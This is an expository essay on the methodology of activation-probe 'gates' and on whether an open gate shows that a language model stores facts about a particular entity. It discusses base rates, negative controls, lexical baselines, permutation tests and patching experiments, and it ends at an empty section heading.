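# Whether activation-based gates can show that a language model stores knowledge about a specific entity

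## What a gate reads and what it means for a fact to be stored

A large language model picks up facts, such as a country's capital or an athlete's sport, as it learns to predict the next piece of text in its training data. These facts are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but there is no index of which facts are there. The model can also write fluent sentences about people who appear nowhere in its training data. An activation-based gate is a rule that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, to decide whether to answer from memory, look the fact up, decline, or switch on an extra memory attached to the model. Such gates can be useful on average, but it is harder to tell whether an open gate shows that the model stores anything about the particular person in the question.

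In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four models of the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to say in one Polish sentence who a named person is. The names were those of 42 famous athletes, among them the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 real but obscure athletes, and 42 invented ones in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". A gate must predict, before the model writes the first word of its answer, whether the answer will be reliable. The models themselves rarely expressed doubt. An audit of 2,520 sampled answers, a third of them about the invented athletes, found two refusals and one hedge.

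### From activations to a decision

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a running vector that researchers call the residual stream: 1,536 numbers in the smallest Bielik model, 4,096 in the largest. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 and 50 respectively), and each layer adds something to it. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, write this, leaving normalization aside, as

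$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + a_{\ell,i} + m_{\ell,i}$$

where $h_{\ell,i}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which carries information over from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a bank of units called neurons, each of which adds its own fixed pattern to the vector, strongly or weakly depending on what the vector already contains.

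Brzezinka took his main readings at the last token of the question, by which point attention could have combined the name with the wording of the request. The last token of the name gave slightly better separation, but a rare string of letters can disturb the activations there whether or not the model has stored anything about the person.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some label from activations. The usual kind is linear and computes a score

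$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

by multiplying each number in the vector $h$ by a coefficient, adding up the products, and adding a constant. Training sets $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples, here 1 for the famous athletes and 0 for the invented ones. Logistic regression, the common method, converts the score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and chooses the coefficients so that $p$ comes out high for the ones and low for the zeros. With 1,536 coefficients and only 84 names, a probe could separate almost any labelling of the names it trained on, so Brzezinka scored each name with a probe fitted to other names. An entity that played no part in training or tuning the gate is a held-out entity. It is held out from the gate only; the model may have read about it thousands of times.

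The probe becomes a gate once someone picks a threshold $t$. The model answers from memory if $s > t$ and otherwise searches or declines. In a false acceptance, the model answers about someone it knows nothing about, and the user gets an invented biography. In a false rejection, the gate blocks a question that the model would have answered correctly. The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a wrong answer is four times as bad as a needless search, and $p$ is the true probability that the model's answer will be right. Answering then has an expected loss of $4(1-p)$ and searching has an expected loss of $p$, so the model should answer from memory only when $p$ exceeds 0.8.

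That second supposition is easy to get wrong. For *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka calibrated a probe to separate real entities from invented ones, then compared its probabilities with how often four models answered incorrectly. The average gap, in probability, ranged from 0.41 to 0.64. The probe did what it was trained to do, which was to estimate whether an entity was real or invented, not whether a model would answer correctly.

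Researchers compare probes without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three famous athletes score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three invented ones score 0.8, −0.5 and −1.2. The famous athlete scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.8), so the AUROC is 8/9, about 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering is 1.0. A threshold of 0 would accept all three famous athletes and one invented one, while a threshold of 1 would reject all three invented athletes and one famous one. The choice of threshold doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

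Brzezinka's probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 at telling famous athletes from invented ones. These scores come from the best layer in each model, and choosing the best of several dozen layers inflates any probe's score. He therefore shuffled the labels a thousand times and repeated the whole search each time, including the choice of layer. One shuffle in twenty still reached roughly 0.72 to 0.74, so that range is a more sensible baseline than 0.5, and the real scores are well above it.

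### What an open gate may be detecting

Famous and invented athletes differ in several ways, though, including how often their names appear in text, how ordinary the spelling looks, and whether the model has facts about them. A high AUROC shows that the probe found some difference, but not which one. There are at least four conditions that a gate might be detecting.

A *stored-fact context* is the kind of prompt that calls for a fact held in the model's weights or in an added memory, regardless of which entity it names. "Who is Roman Lewandowicz?" is a stored-fact context even though the man does not exist, while a request to shorten a paragraph is not. A gate that learned only to tell factual questions from other requests would open for Lewandowicz as readily as for Lewandowski. Brzezinka's athlete data rule out this explanation by design. All 126 prompts have the same wording apart from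 the name, so any difference in score has to come from the name.

*Familiarity* is an internal signal that a name resembles those the model met often in training. It does not imply that the model can recall any fact about the entity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines questions by default, and a "known entities" feature suppresses that default. The feature activates for the basketball player Michael Jordan, and the model answers questions about him. It declines questions about an unknown "Michael Batkin." Sometimes the feature activates for a name the model recognizes but knows nothing else about, and the model makes up an answer.

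A related label is exposure, which records whether an entity occurred in the pretraining data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can predict this label from activations, most accurately in the layers just before the middle. The paper calls this the model's knowledge boundary, which seems to me to overstate what the label shows, because a name could occur in a table of race results and the model may have learned nothing from it.

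A model has *usable knowledge* of an entity if it can give correct facts about it when asked in an ordinary way. For example, a model that correctly describes Lewandowski's career from its weights has usable knowledge of him, even if the memory a developer attached to it lists only lower-league players and so omits him. Usable knowledge is the most direct support for an *entity-level claim*, the claim that the model stores at least one retrievable fact about that entity.

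A *record in an added memory* is an entry about the entity in a store that sits beside the model's original weights. The memory in *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) takes the highest-scoring entry as a candidate answer to each question, even when the store doesn't contain the fact. A logistic-regression gate therefore estimates the probability that the candidate is correct. If the gate accepts the candidate, the system copies out the stored answer token by token. Otherwise, the rest of the model answers alone. Adding an entry changes no parameter of the base model, so a developer could add a record about an obscure goalkeeper without making the base model any more familiar with his name.

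### When a fact counts as stored

An entity-level claim also depends on what "stores" means, and researchers use several tests for it.

The simplest way to test whether a model knows an entity is to ask it questions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded everything in between. They acknowledge that a model may guess an attribute of an entity it does not know, or know facts they didn't test. Gottesman and Geva use a fractional score instead of a yes or no. Pythia 12B, for example, scored 0.67 on twelve questions about George Washington. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter standard. They count a model as knowing a fact only if it answers each of four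 questions about it, two phrasings in each direction, correctly in more than half of the gradable attempts.

Another test uses the model's internal states to rank possible answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the states that a model produces for a question paired with a candidate answer. In 9% of their questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Their definition assumes that the classifier never trained on the fact under test, because otherwise the classifier might have learned the fact itself.

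A model may also produce a fact in response to one question but not another. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model can say correctly where Oasis played its first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They call a fact encoded if the model reproduces it in a setting close to its training text, such as the original Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts, yet they could not recall 25 to 33% without intermediate reasoning. The related-work survey in *From Storage to Access* (2026) cites experiments in which storage was more certain, because researchers had put the fact into the weights through a controlled corpus, and the model still could not produce it.

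Interventions can provide stronger evidence than prompts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for single MLP neurons tied to one entity and activates them at a placeholder token used in place of a name. This can restore access to facts about the matching entity. Comparison with a wrong neuron helps show that the effect comes from the particular neuron and would not result from activating just any neuron.

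The broader tests find more knowledge, but they also give a model more ways to produce an answer it has not stored. A long passage narrows the plausible completions, and reasoning can derive a fact from other facts. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch reasoning off when they test encoding, and they try to choose answers that a reader could not guess from the passage.

How a gate should be scored therefore depends on what "stored" means. Suppose the gate opens on the question about the Boardwalk club and the model names the wrong band. If "stored" means that the model produces the fact on request, the gate has made a false acceptance. If it means that some prompt can recover the fact, the gate may have been right and recall may have failed afterwards. Consistent correct answers are decent evidence that a fact is stored, but a wrong answer doesn't show that it is missing, because another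 prompt might recover it. The model may therefore store a good deal about some of the entities labeled "unknown" in a probe's training data.

### Why people want gates

One reason to use an external gate is that it could make a model abstain when it would otherwise answer wrongly. In Brzezinka's second study, the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models never refused in 1,600 answers each, and they got between 84 and 98% of the entities wrong. The test set ranged from well-known names to invented ones.

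Another is routing, where the system sends only doubtful questions to a search tool. Timing matters a lot here, and the probe can act before the model has written anything because it needs only one pass through the prompt. Semantic entropy, a rival method, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It predicted errors better on average in the same study, but it needed five generated answers and another model call to compare them.

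Developers may also want to check what a model has learned or forgotten. When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, their probe's scores for those entities rose, while scores for other entities tended to fall. They suggest using such scores to find gaps in a model's knowledge that call for more training.

Routing questions requires less of a gate than auditing what a model stores. Brzezinka found that Bielik-11B answered correctly 6% of the time for the tenth of entities with the fewest Wikipedia views and 68% for the tenth with the most, so a router's gate that responded only to familiarity could still prevent many errors. An auditor who certifies that a model has retained or lost the facts about one obscure goalkeeper is making a claim about that specific person. Good average performance over famous and invented names does not support that claim.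 The gate would have to distinguish him from other real goalkeepers about whom the model stores nothing, when the same question is asked about each.

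## The argument from an open gate to a stored entity

Suppose a gate opens on a question about that goalkeeper. The conclusion that the model stores at least one retrievable fact about him rests on four premises:

1. The gate separates entities the model stores from entities it doesn't store.
2. The separation does not come from the domain, the wording of the question or the form of the name.
3. It holds for entities that played no part in training or tuning the gate.
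4. What the gate registers is content about the entity, and not mere exposure to the name.

Some of these premises can hold for a gate while others fail, and a single high score rarely shows which ones hold. Each premise therefore needs a test that could refute it.

### Choosing the cases a gate must reject

The choice of negatives, the cases a gate should reject, strongly affects how well the gate appears to separate stored from unstored entities. A same-domain negative has the same form and domain as the positives but concerns an entity the model does not store.

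A hypothetical gate opens on 95% of all questions about athletes, whoever the athlete is, and on 5% of unrelated text. The 5% is realistic, since a memory gate in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) opens on 3.5% and 4.0% of unrelated prompts in the two models tested. Given 100 questions about stored athletes and 100 unrelated passages, the hypothetical gate opens on 95 of the questions and stays closed on 95 of the passages. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of those two success rates, is 0.95. Replacing the passages with 100 questions about athletes the model does not store lowers the balanced accuracy to (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.50, which is chance level, because the gate opens on 95 of these questions too and stays closed on only five.

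Bayes' rule gives the value of an opening as evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{stored}\mid\text{open})}{P(\text{unstored}\mid\text{open})} = \frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{unstored})} \times \frac{P(\text{open}\mid\text{stored})}{P(\text{open}\mid\text{unstored})}$$

The last fraction is the factor by which the gate's opening changes the odds. For athlete questions versus unrelated text, it is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so an opening is good evidence that someone has asked about an athlete. For stored versus unstored athletes, it is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so an opening doesn't change the odds that the model stores this athlete.

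A pooled AUROC can hide this completely. AUROC counts pairs of one positive and one negative, and every pair contains exactly one kind of negative. The pooled figure is therefore a weighted mean,

$$A = \sum_k \pi_k A_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of negatives of kind $k$ and $A_k$ is the AUROC against that kind alone. If 90% of the negatives are unrelated text, which the gate separates perfectly, and 10% are same-domain negatives, on which it is at chance, the result is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Another gate could score 0.95 against both kinds and report the same number. Giving the AUROC for each kind of negative separately removes the ambiguity.

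Mixing domains causes a similar problem even when every prompt asks for a fact. Suppose a model stores knowledge about 80 of 100 cities and 20 of 100 athletes, and the gate scores every city 1 and every athlete 0. Across all pairs of one stored and one unstored entity, the gate scores the stored entity higher in 64% and ties in another 32%. Ties count half, so its AUROC is 0.80. Among cities alone or athletes alone, it is 0.5.

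### How often an opening is right

Now suppose the gate does distinguish athletes, opening for 90% of those the model stores and 20% of those it doesn't. If the model stores 10% of the athletes people ask about, then among 1,000 of them the gate opens for 90 of the 100 stored athletes and 180 of the 900 unstored ones. The model therefore stores only 90 of the 270 athletes for whom the gate opens, or one in three. An open gate is evidence that the model stores an athlete, since it raises the odds by a factor of 4.5, from 1:9 to 1:2, but the athlete is still more likely to be unstored. If the model stored half of the athletes, 82% of those for whom the same gate opened would be stored. The AUROC would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common stored entities are.

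The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.1% for nine openings in ten to be right at the 10% base rate. Small test sets can't establish a rate that low. Even if a gate rejected all 42 obscure athletes in Brzezinka's set, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 7% at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate only about 59% of openings would be right. An auditor would need roughly 270 same-domain negatives without a single false alarm to establish a rate of 1.1%.

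### Ruling out the wording and the name

Same-domain negatives control for domain, provided that positives and negatives share the same question. When Brzezinka first tested whether probes transfer between entity types, his prompts asked "who is" a person but "what is" a city, and the worst transfer score was 0.637. He then used one neutral question, "What do you know about…?", for both writers and cities. With this question, probes trained on writers scored 0.999 to 1.000 on cities in all four models. Probes trained on cities still scored only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers, so the wording did not fully explain the weaker transfer.

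To control for the name itself, a gate should be compared with a lexical baseline, a classifier that uses only the text and not the model's activations. Its score shows how well spelling and word choice alone can separate the examples. Researchers on membership inference, who try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, now insist on this comparison. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) separated training texts from other texts with dates and simple word counts, without using the model. In *Leak It* (2026), a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.970 on WikiMIA, a popular test set whose two halves come from different periods, but 0.646 on a better-matched set.

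Detectors of made-up answers have the same weakness. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a text-similarity score reached 0.98 on HaluEval, a test set whose prompts contain both the correct and the made-up answer. They flag any detector that scores within 0.05 of the text baseline. Most of the 22 methods they tested performed near chance under controlled conditions, although two supervised probes did well on one of the cleaner test sets.

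A probe that only matches its lexical baseline may still detect something beyond lexical features, but its score is no evidence that it does. Beating the baseline is some evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because a language model may register subtler spelling patterns than a small classifier can. Brzezinka's baseline for names, for instance, scored lower than his probes, but he does not treat the difference as free of lexical influence.

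The choice of invented names also affects how hard the test is. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) asked three recent models about synthetic names and about slightly altered names of public figures. The models claimed to know 5 to 20% of the synthetic names, but they mistook 66 to 95% of the altered names for those of the real people. These results come from the models' answers rather than their activations, but they suggest that testing a gate only on thoroughly unfamiliar names makes the test easy.

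*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a stricter standard for probes that look for leaked test questions. If nothing had leaked, a person who saw only an item's text should do no better than chance at guessing which of the two sets it came from. Only random assignment before training guarantees this. The equivalent for entities would be to list 200 obscure athletes, pick 100 at random, and teach the model or its added memory facts about only those 100. Any differences in spelling, fame and nationality between the two groups would then be due to chance. Nobody randomly assigned the facts that a model learned in pretraining, so researchers have to match the groups as well as they can.

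### Splitting by entity

If one question about Lewandowski is in the training set and another is in the test set, a correct decision on the second may only repeat the label a researcher gave the first. An entity-disjoint split prevents this by assigning each entity, with all its questions, spellings and translations, to either training or testing. The layer and threshold should also be chosen using only the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly separate selection from testing when they compare probing methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They choose a method on validation data and report its score on separate test data.

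Whether the training and test sets share entities can change the result substantially. In his second study, Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same entities, and vice versa. The probes kept 96 to 101% of their within-language AUROC. But the names were identical in both languages, so every name in the test had also appeared in training. When he repeated the experiment with different entities in training and testing, probes on the four Bielik models kept 98 to 100%, while those on the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74 to 93%. For Gemma-4, some of the apparent transfer between languages had probably come from the repeated names.

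The held-out entities must include both stored and unstored ones from the same domain, and a test other than the gate must show which are which. Otherwise, a gate that opens for every new athlete would appear to generalize perfectly.

### Random labels and repeated searches

A probe may also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar could not help predict these tags, so a probe had to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

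| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes looked equally good on the real task, but the more flexible one was almost as good at learning random labels. The corresponding control for a gate assigns each athlete a random "stored" or "unstored" label and uses it for all questions about that athlete. This control is most informative when the same athletes appear in training and testing. Under an entity-disjoint split, the control score should fall to chance anyway, because the training athletes' labels can't predict a new athlete's random label.

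*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels used as a control make an artificial task whose best solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity does not isolate the probe's capacity to memorize.

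Another control shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes successive states of a model, where the position of a state already helps to predict success. Its control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 and 0.263 AUROC in two models. A similar control for a gate would shuffle "stored" and "unstored" separately among athletes and among cities. The city detector described earlier would still score about 0.80 after the shuffle, so its selectivity would be zero.

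A permutation test, like the one Brzezinka ran on his athlete labels, has to allow for the choice of the best layer. If 50 layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of passing some threshold on random labels, at least one would pass 92% of the time. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the true figure is lower and hard to calculate, and the practical remedy is to repeat the entire search on shuffled labels:

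1. Shuffle the labels once and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
2. Refit the probe at each layer, score it on held-out cases and record the best score, $A_b$.
3. Repeat this $B$ times and compare the results with the best score on the real labels, $A_{\text{obs}}$.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the resulting p-value as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : A_b \ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

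so a thousand shuffles that never reach the observed score give 1/1,001, or about 0.001. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) explains why the shuffle has to be the same at every layer: separate shuffles would destroy the correlation between neighbouring layers, which affects how often a run of high scores occurs by chance. In Brzezinka's athlete study, a single shuffle gave best scores of only 0.62 to 0.64, well below the baseline of 0.72 to 0.74 that he got by repeating the full search.

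Other choices that depend on the data need the same treatment. Braun first got a p-value of 0.0075 from a permutation test that held one estimated correction fixed. When he included the uncertainty in that correction, the p-value rose to 0.0745 and the finding was no longer significant. Cross-validation also widens the spread of chance scores, so *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) runs its whole procedure on pure noise to see how often it gives a false positive.

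Selection does not always distort the score much. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), choosing settings inside the training data changed the score by only 0.005 in one model, and in another the usual procedure had slightly understated it. Brzezinka's probes still averaged 0.977 to 0.993 when he chose the layer on half of the athletes and scored it on the other half. These checks rule out luck as the explanation for the scores, but fame or spelling could still explain them.

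### From exposure to content

A gate could pass every test so far and still respond only to how often a name appeared in the model's training data. To test whether it responds to stored knowledge, an auditor would choose athletes with similar exposure, ask the model about each, and check whether the gate opens more readily for those the model describes correctly. Wikipedia page views are a common but imperfect proxy for exposure. If the gate's scores were unrelated to recall among equally prominent athletes, that would be strong evidence against the claim that it responds to stored knowledge.

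The facts must be hard to guess, because a model asked about a Polish athlete with a Polish name can answer "a Polish footballer" and often be right. Correct answers about the athlete's club and year of birth are better evidence. An open gate followed by a wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may store a fact but fail to recall it when asked, as Calderon and colleagues found for many encoded facts.

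Interventions can test whether recall depends on the activation the gate measures. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, suppressing a single neuron made a model much worse at retrieving facts about one entity but left recall about control entities close to normal. This effect is specific to the entity and concerns its facts. An intervention that only changed how readily the model answers would be weaker evidence, since a model that answers more readily could be inventing more.

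### What a closed gate leaves open

If the model stores 10% of the 1,000 athletes, the gate with 90% hits and 20% false alarms stays closed for 730 athletes, 10 of whom the model does store. A closed gate therefore lowers the probability that the model stores a given athlete from 10% to about 1.4%, which is useful evidence of absence but not proof. If the model stored half of the athletes, a closed gate would lower the probability from 50% to about 11%.

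These numbers assume that the 90% hit rate applies to the goalkeeper in question, which may not be true. A linear probe reads one layer at one token and can detect only what a weighted sum of those activations captures. Braun, reviewing earlier work on probes, concludes that a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point. The fact might be readable at another layer, with a nonlinear probe, or only when the question uses the goalkeeper's nickname.

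A model can also store a fact without using it in its answer. Braun adopts this distinction between memorizing an item and exploiting it from the study of leaked test questions. In such a case, a gate trained to predict correct answers would rightly stay closed even though the fact is in the weights.

### When useful odds are enough

An engineer who builds a router might reply that it needs none of this, only good odds over many questions.

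That is a fair reply, but whether it holds depends on how confident the system must be to skip the search and on what share of the athletes the model stores. Suppose, as before, that the system should answer from memory only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Assume also that the model always answers correctly about the athletes it stores and wrongly about the others. If it stores half of them, the chance of a correct answer when the gate opens is 82%, just enough to skip the search. If it stores 10%, that chance is 33%, and the system should search whether the gate is open or closed. The gate still distinguishes stored athletes from the others as well as before, but it no longer affects whether the system should search.

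Searching also has risks. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), retrieval is useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tested routers, which decide whether to search, with LLaMA 3.1-8B on 500 questions from each of six collections. On TriviaQA, the model was right 63.6% of the time without searching and 61.0% when it always searched. A router that always made the right choice would have reached 73.6%.

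The main comparison was between routers that use the model's own uncertainty and routers that use outside information, such as the page views of the entities in a question or the type of question. On every collection, the best single outside feature came within 1.4 percentage points, or seven questions, of the best uncertainty method. Neither approach came near the perfect router on TriviaQA. Page views come from Wikipedia's records and contain no measurement of the model. If a router can do about as well with them, a router's success is poor evidence that it has detected what the model stores.

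The engineer's reply also depends on the questions staying roughly the same. A gate tuned on questions from a general audience, which asks mostly about famous players, could regularly let through invented biographies on a lower-league fan site. The gate's designers would have to measure the error rate again on that site's questions, with same-domain negatives taken from the players its readers ask about.

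The reply does not help with an audit. If a developer offers a closed gate as evidence that the facts about the goalkeeper are gone, the auditor must still test the model's knowledge of him in many ways, including with passages cut off just before a fact, and compare its answers with those of a model that never trained on the facts.

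## Signals shared by a whole class of stored facts

Gates do best at detecting states that many stored facts have in common. For example, a model's activations when it answers from memory differ from those when it copies an answer from a passage, and the difference looks much the same whichever fact it is recalling. A probe can learn this difference from one set of entities and detect it for entities not in its training set. That success is not evidence about what the model stores on each new entity.

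### Memory or the passage

A chatbot with a company's refund policy in its prompt may still answer from memory and get the policy wrong. To detect such cases, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model takes an answer from its weights or from the text in front of it. They needed examples in which only one of these sources could supply the answer, so they built a dataset called AttriWiki from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. The procedure ran separately for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B:

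1. A helper model, GPT-4o mini, picks up to three named entities from a passage, leaving out the subject of the article.
2. The model under study gets three chances to produce each name without seeing it: a dialogue in which one speaker describes the entity and the other names it, a direct question, and the passage cut off before the first mention. One success is enough to count the entity as known.
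3. If the entity is known, the helper removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall the name. If it is unknown, the name stays in, and the helper removes some other entity so that signs of editing don't give the label away.
4. The passage ends with a cue such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", and the model completes it. The researchers record the activations at the first token the model writes and at the last token of the name.

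The probes then labeled each completion as coming from memory or from the passage. Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, which scores each label on missed cases and false alarms and averages the two labels' scores, with 1.0 being perfect. A linear probe on a weighted mix of layers scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first written token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. A small neural network did slightly better, reaching 0.96 at best. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording only partly predicts the label. The researchers split the data by article, not by entity, so repeated names may account for some of the score.

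Without retraining, the linear probe was right on 94 to 99.9% of questions from two other collections, SQuAD and WebQuestions (the paper's abstract gives 92 to 99%). But a rule that only checked for a passage would get both collections entirely right, because every SQuAD question comes with a passage containing the answer and no WebQuestions question has one. The probe did better than that rule would when Brink and colleagues paired facts the model knew with unrelated passages, labelling 92% of the answers as memory. Accuracy fell to 72% for the linear probe and 54% for the neural network when the unrelated passages contained the answer's exact words.

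In AttriWiki, every memory example concerns an entity the model knows, and every passage example concerns one it doesn't, so a probe could score just as well by detecting whether the model knows the entity rather than where its answer came from. To separate these possibilities, Brink and colleagues used questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage. The probe labelled 87% of these answers as coming from the passage, and they reasonably conclude that it does more than detect whether a fact is stored. An auditor therefore couldn't rely on a gate that opened only on "memory", because it would have stayed closed for 87% of these facts even though the model could recall all of them.

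The opposite error is also possible. If someone asks about the invented person Roman Lewandowicz without supplying a passage, any biography the model writes comes from its weights, so "memory" is the correct label for the source even though the model has no facts about him. AttriWiki has no memory examples about unknown entities, so its results don't show how the probe would label this case.

Whether a model answers from memory or from context also depends heavily on the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. With the same countries and the same weights, rephrasing the question changed how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by as much as 95 percentage points (the abstract puts the largest change at 80).

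They also asked the questions without the false statements. GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly. When these models repeated a false author, they apparently had no correct one stored, or none that this prompt could elicit. On capitals, models with 1.4 billion parameters or more were right at least 85% of the time, so when they repeated a false capital, they were usually overriding a fact they had stored. A gate that correctly detected that the answer came from the prompt would give the same reading whether or not the model had stored the fact.

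A model also need not use a signal that can be read from its activations. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) presented false claims either with authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or as unverified rumours. A direction that marked authority on questions about states also separated high from low authority on questions about countries, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.995 to 1.000. Changing the wording shifted the share of answers that followed the claim by 45 to 49 percentage points, but intervening along the direction at a single layer shifted the choice by at most 4 points. However, single-layer interventions are a weak test of whether a model uses a signal. On colour questions, exchanging values at eight layers along directions learned from those questions reproduced 68% of the wording's effect in a Qwen model.

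### A retrieval state borrowed from another fact

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) invented the facts used in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, so they knew exactly which ones their models had been trained on. They trained Pythia-410M, a small model with 24 layers, on fictional countries and capitals written only as statements of the form "The capital of X is Y." Afterwards, the model correctly completed "The capital of X is" for 99.5% of 300 test facts, but "- Capital of X:" for none of them.

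Another copy of the model was first trained on a separate set of facts in five forms, including questions and dialogues. It then received the same training on the test facts, again only as statements, and got 97.7% right in the list form. The copies had learned the test facts as statements almost equally well, but the first copy lacked a way to retrieve them in response to a list entry.

Jang and colleagues looked for the cause in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They used patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another:

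1. Run the model on "The capital of X is", where it succeeds, and save the vector at the last token as it enters layer 4, counting from 0.
2. Run the same model on "- Capital of X:", where it fails.
3. In this second run, replace the vector at the last token, again at layer 4, with the saved one. Leave the rest of the prompt alone and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Keep the replacement in place while the model writes, and check whether its answer begins with the right capital.
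5. Repeat with vectors saved from other prompts and at other layers.

With the vector from the same fact, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.963. With the vector from a different country's capital, it rose to 0.951. Most of the other donor prompts worked nearly as well at this layer:

| Source of the inserted vector | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same country, capital | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.779 |
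| Different country, capital | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.701 |
| "The currency of X is" | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| "The population of X is" | 0.948 | 0.928 | 0.735 |
| "The weather today is" | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.018 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When the saved vector came from a different country, the model still named the capital of the country in the prompt it was completing 95% of the time. If the vector had carried the other country's capital, the model should have named that capital instead. The name of the prompt's country was still in the prompt, and attention could carry information from it to the last token in the later layers. So the inserted vector seems to have helped the model retrieve whatever fact would complete the prompt, without supplying the fact itself.

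The model in this experiment was trained only on capitals, so it should have had no currency or population stored for these invented countries. Vectors from the currency and population prompts still restored the capitals. A state that supports retrieval can therefore arise on a question for which the model has no stored answer.

The weather prompt is a control for how much of the effect comes from the final word. At layer 0, no layer has processed the vector, so inserting it amounts to changing the final colon to "is", and any donor prompt ending in "is" gives the same result, 0.948. At layer 4, the weather vector still restored 0.734, which suggests that most of the effect there comes from the word "is". At layer 6, it restored almost nothing, while vectors from prompts that named a country still restored 0.70 to 0.78. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to the presence of an entity.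 But the weather prompt also contains no request for an attribute, so the layer-6 signal could just as well mark a request for a stored fact. With only one such sentence, they can't distinguish the two explanations.

The pattern was similar in Pythia-1.4B, where the weather vector fell to 0.140 at layer 6 and the others stayed at 0.87 or above. It did not appear in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already answered 60% of the list prompts without help and reached about 99% at layer 6 even with the weather vector.

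A single direction, the difference between the states for "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", accounted for much of the effect in Pythia-410M. Adding it to the list prompt raised accuracy from 0 to 0.921. A direction derived from birth-year prompts worked almost as well for capitals, with an accuracy of 0.910. Putting the list prompt's state into the successful statement prompt cut accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023, although the weights, and so the stored facts, were unchanged.

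Jang and colleagues didn't build a gate, but it is fairly clear that one based on this direction would open on "The capital of X is" and stay closed on "- Capital of X:", although the model stores the same fact in both cases. It would probably also open on "The currency of X is", where the model stores nothing. Such a gate could help predict which wordings will fail, but its output would depend on how the prompt ends and hardly at all on the country.

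### Which batch an entity belongs to

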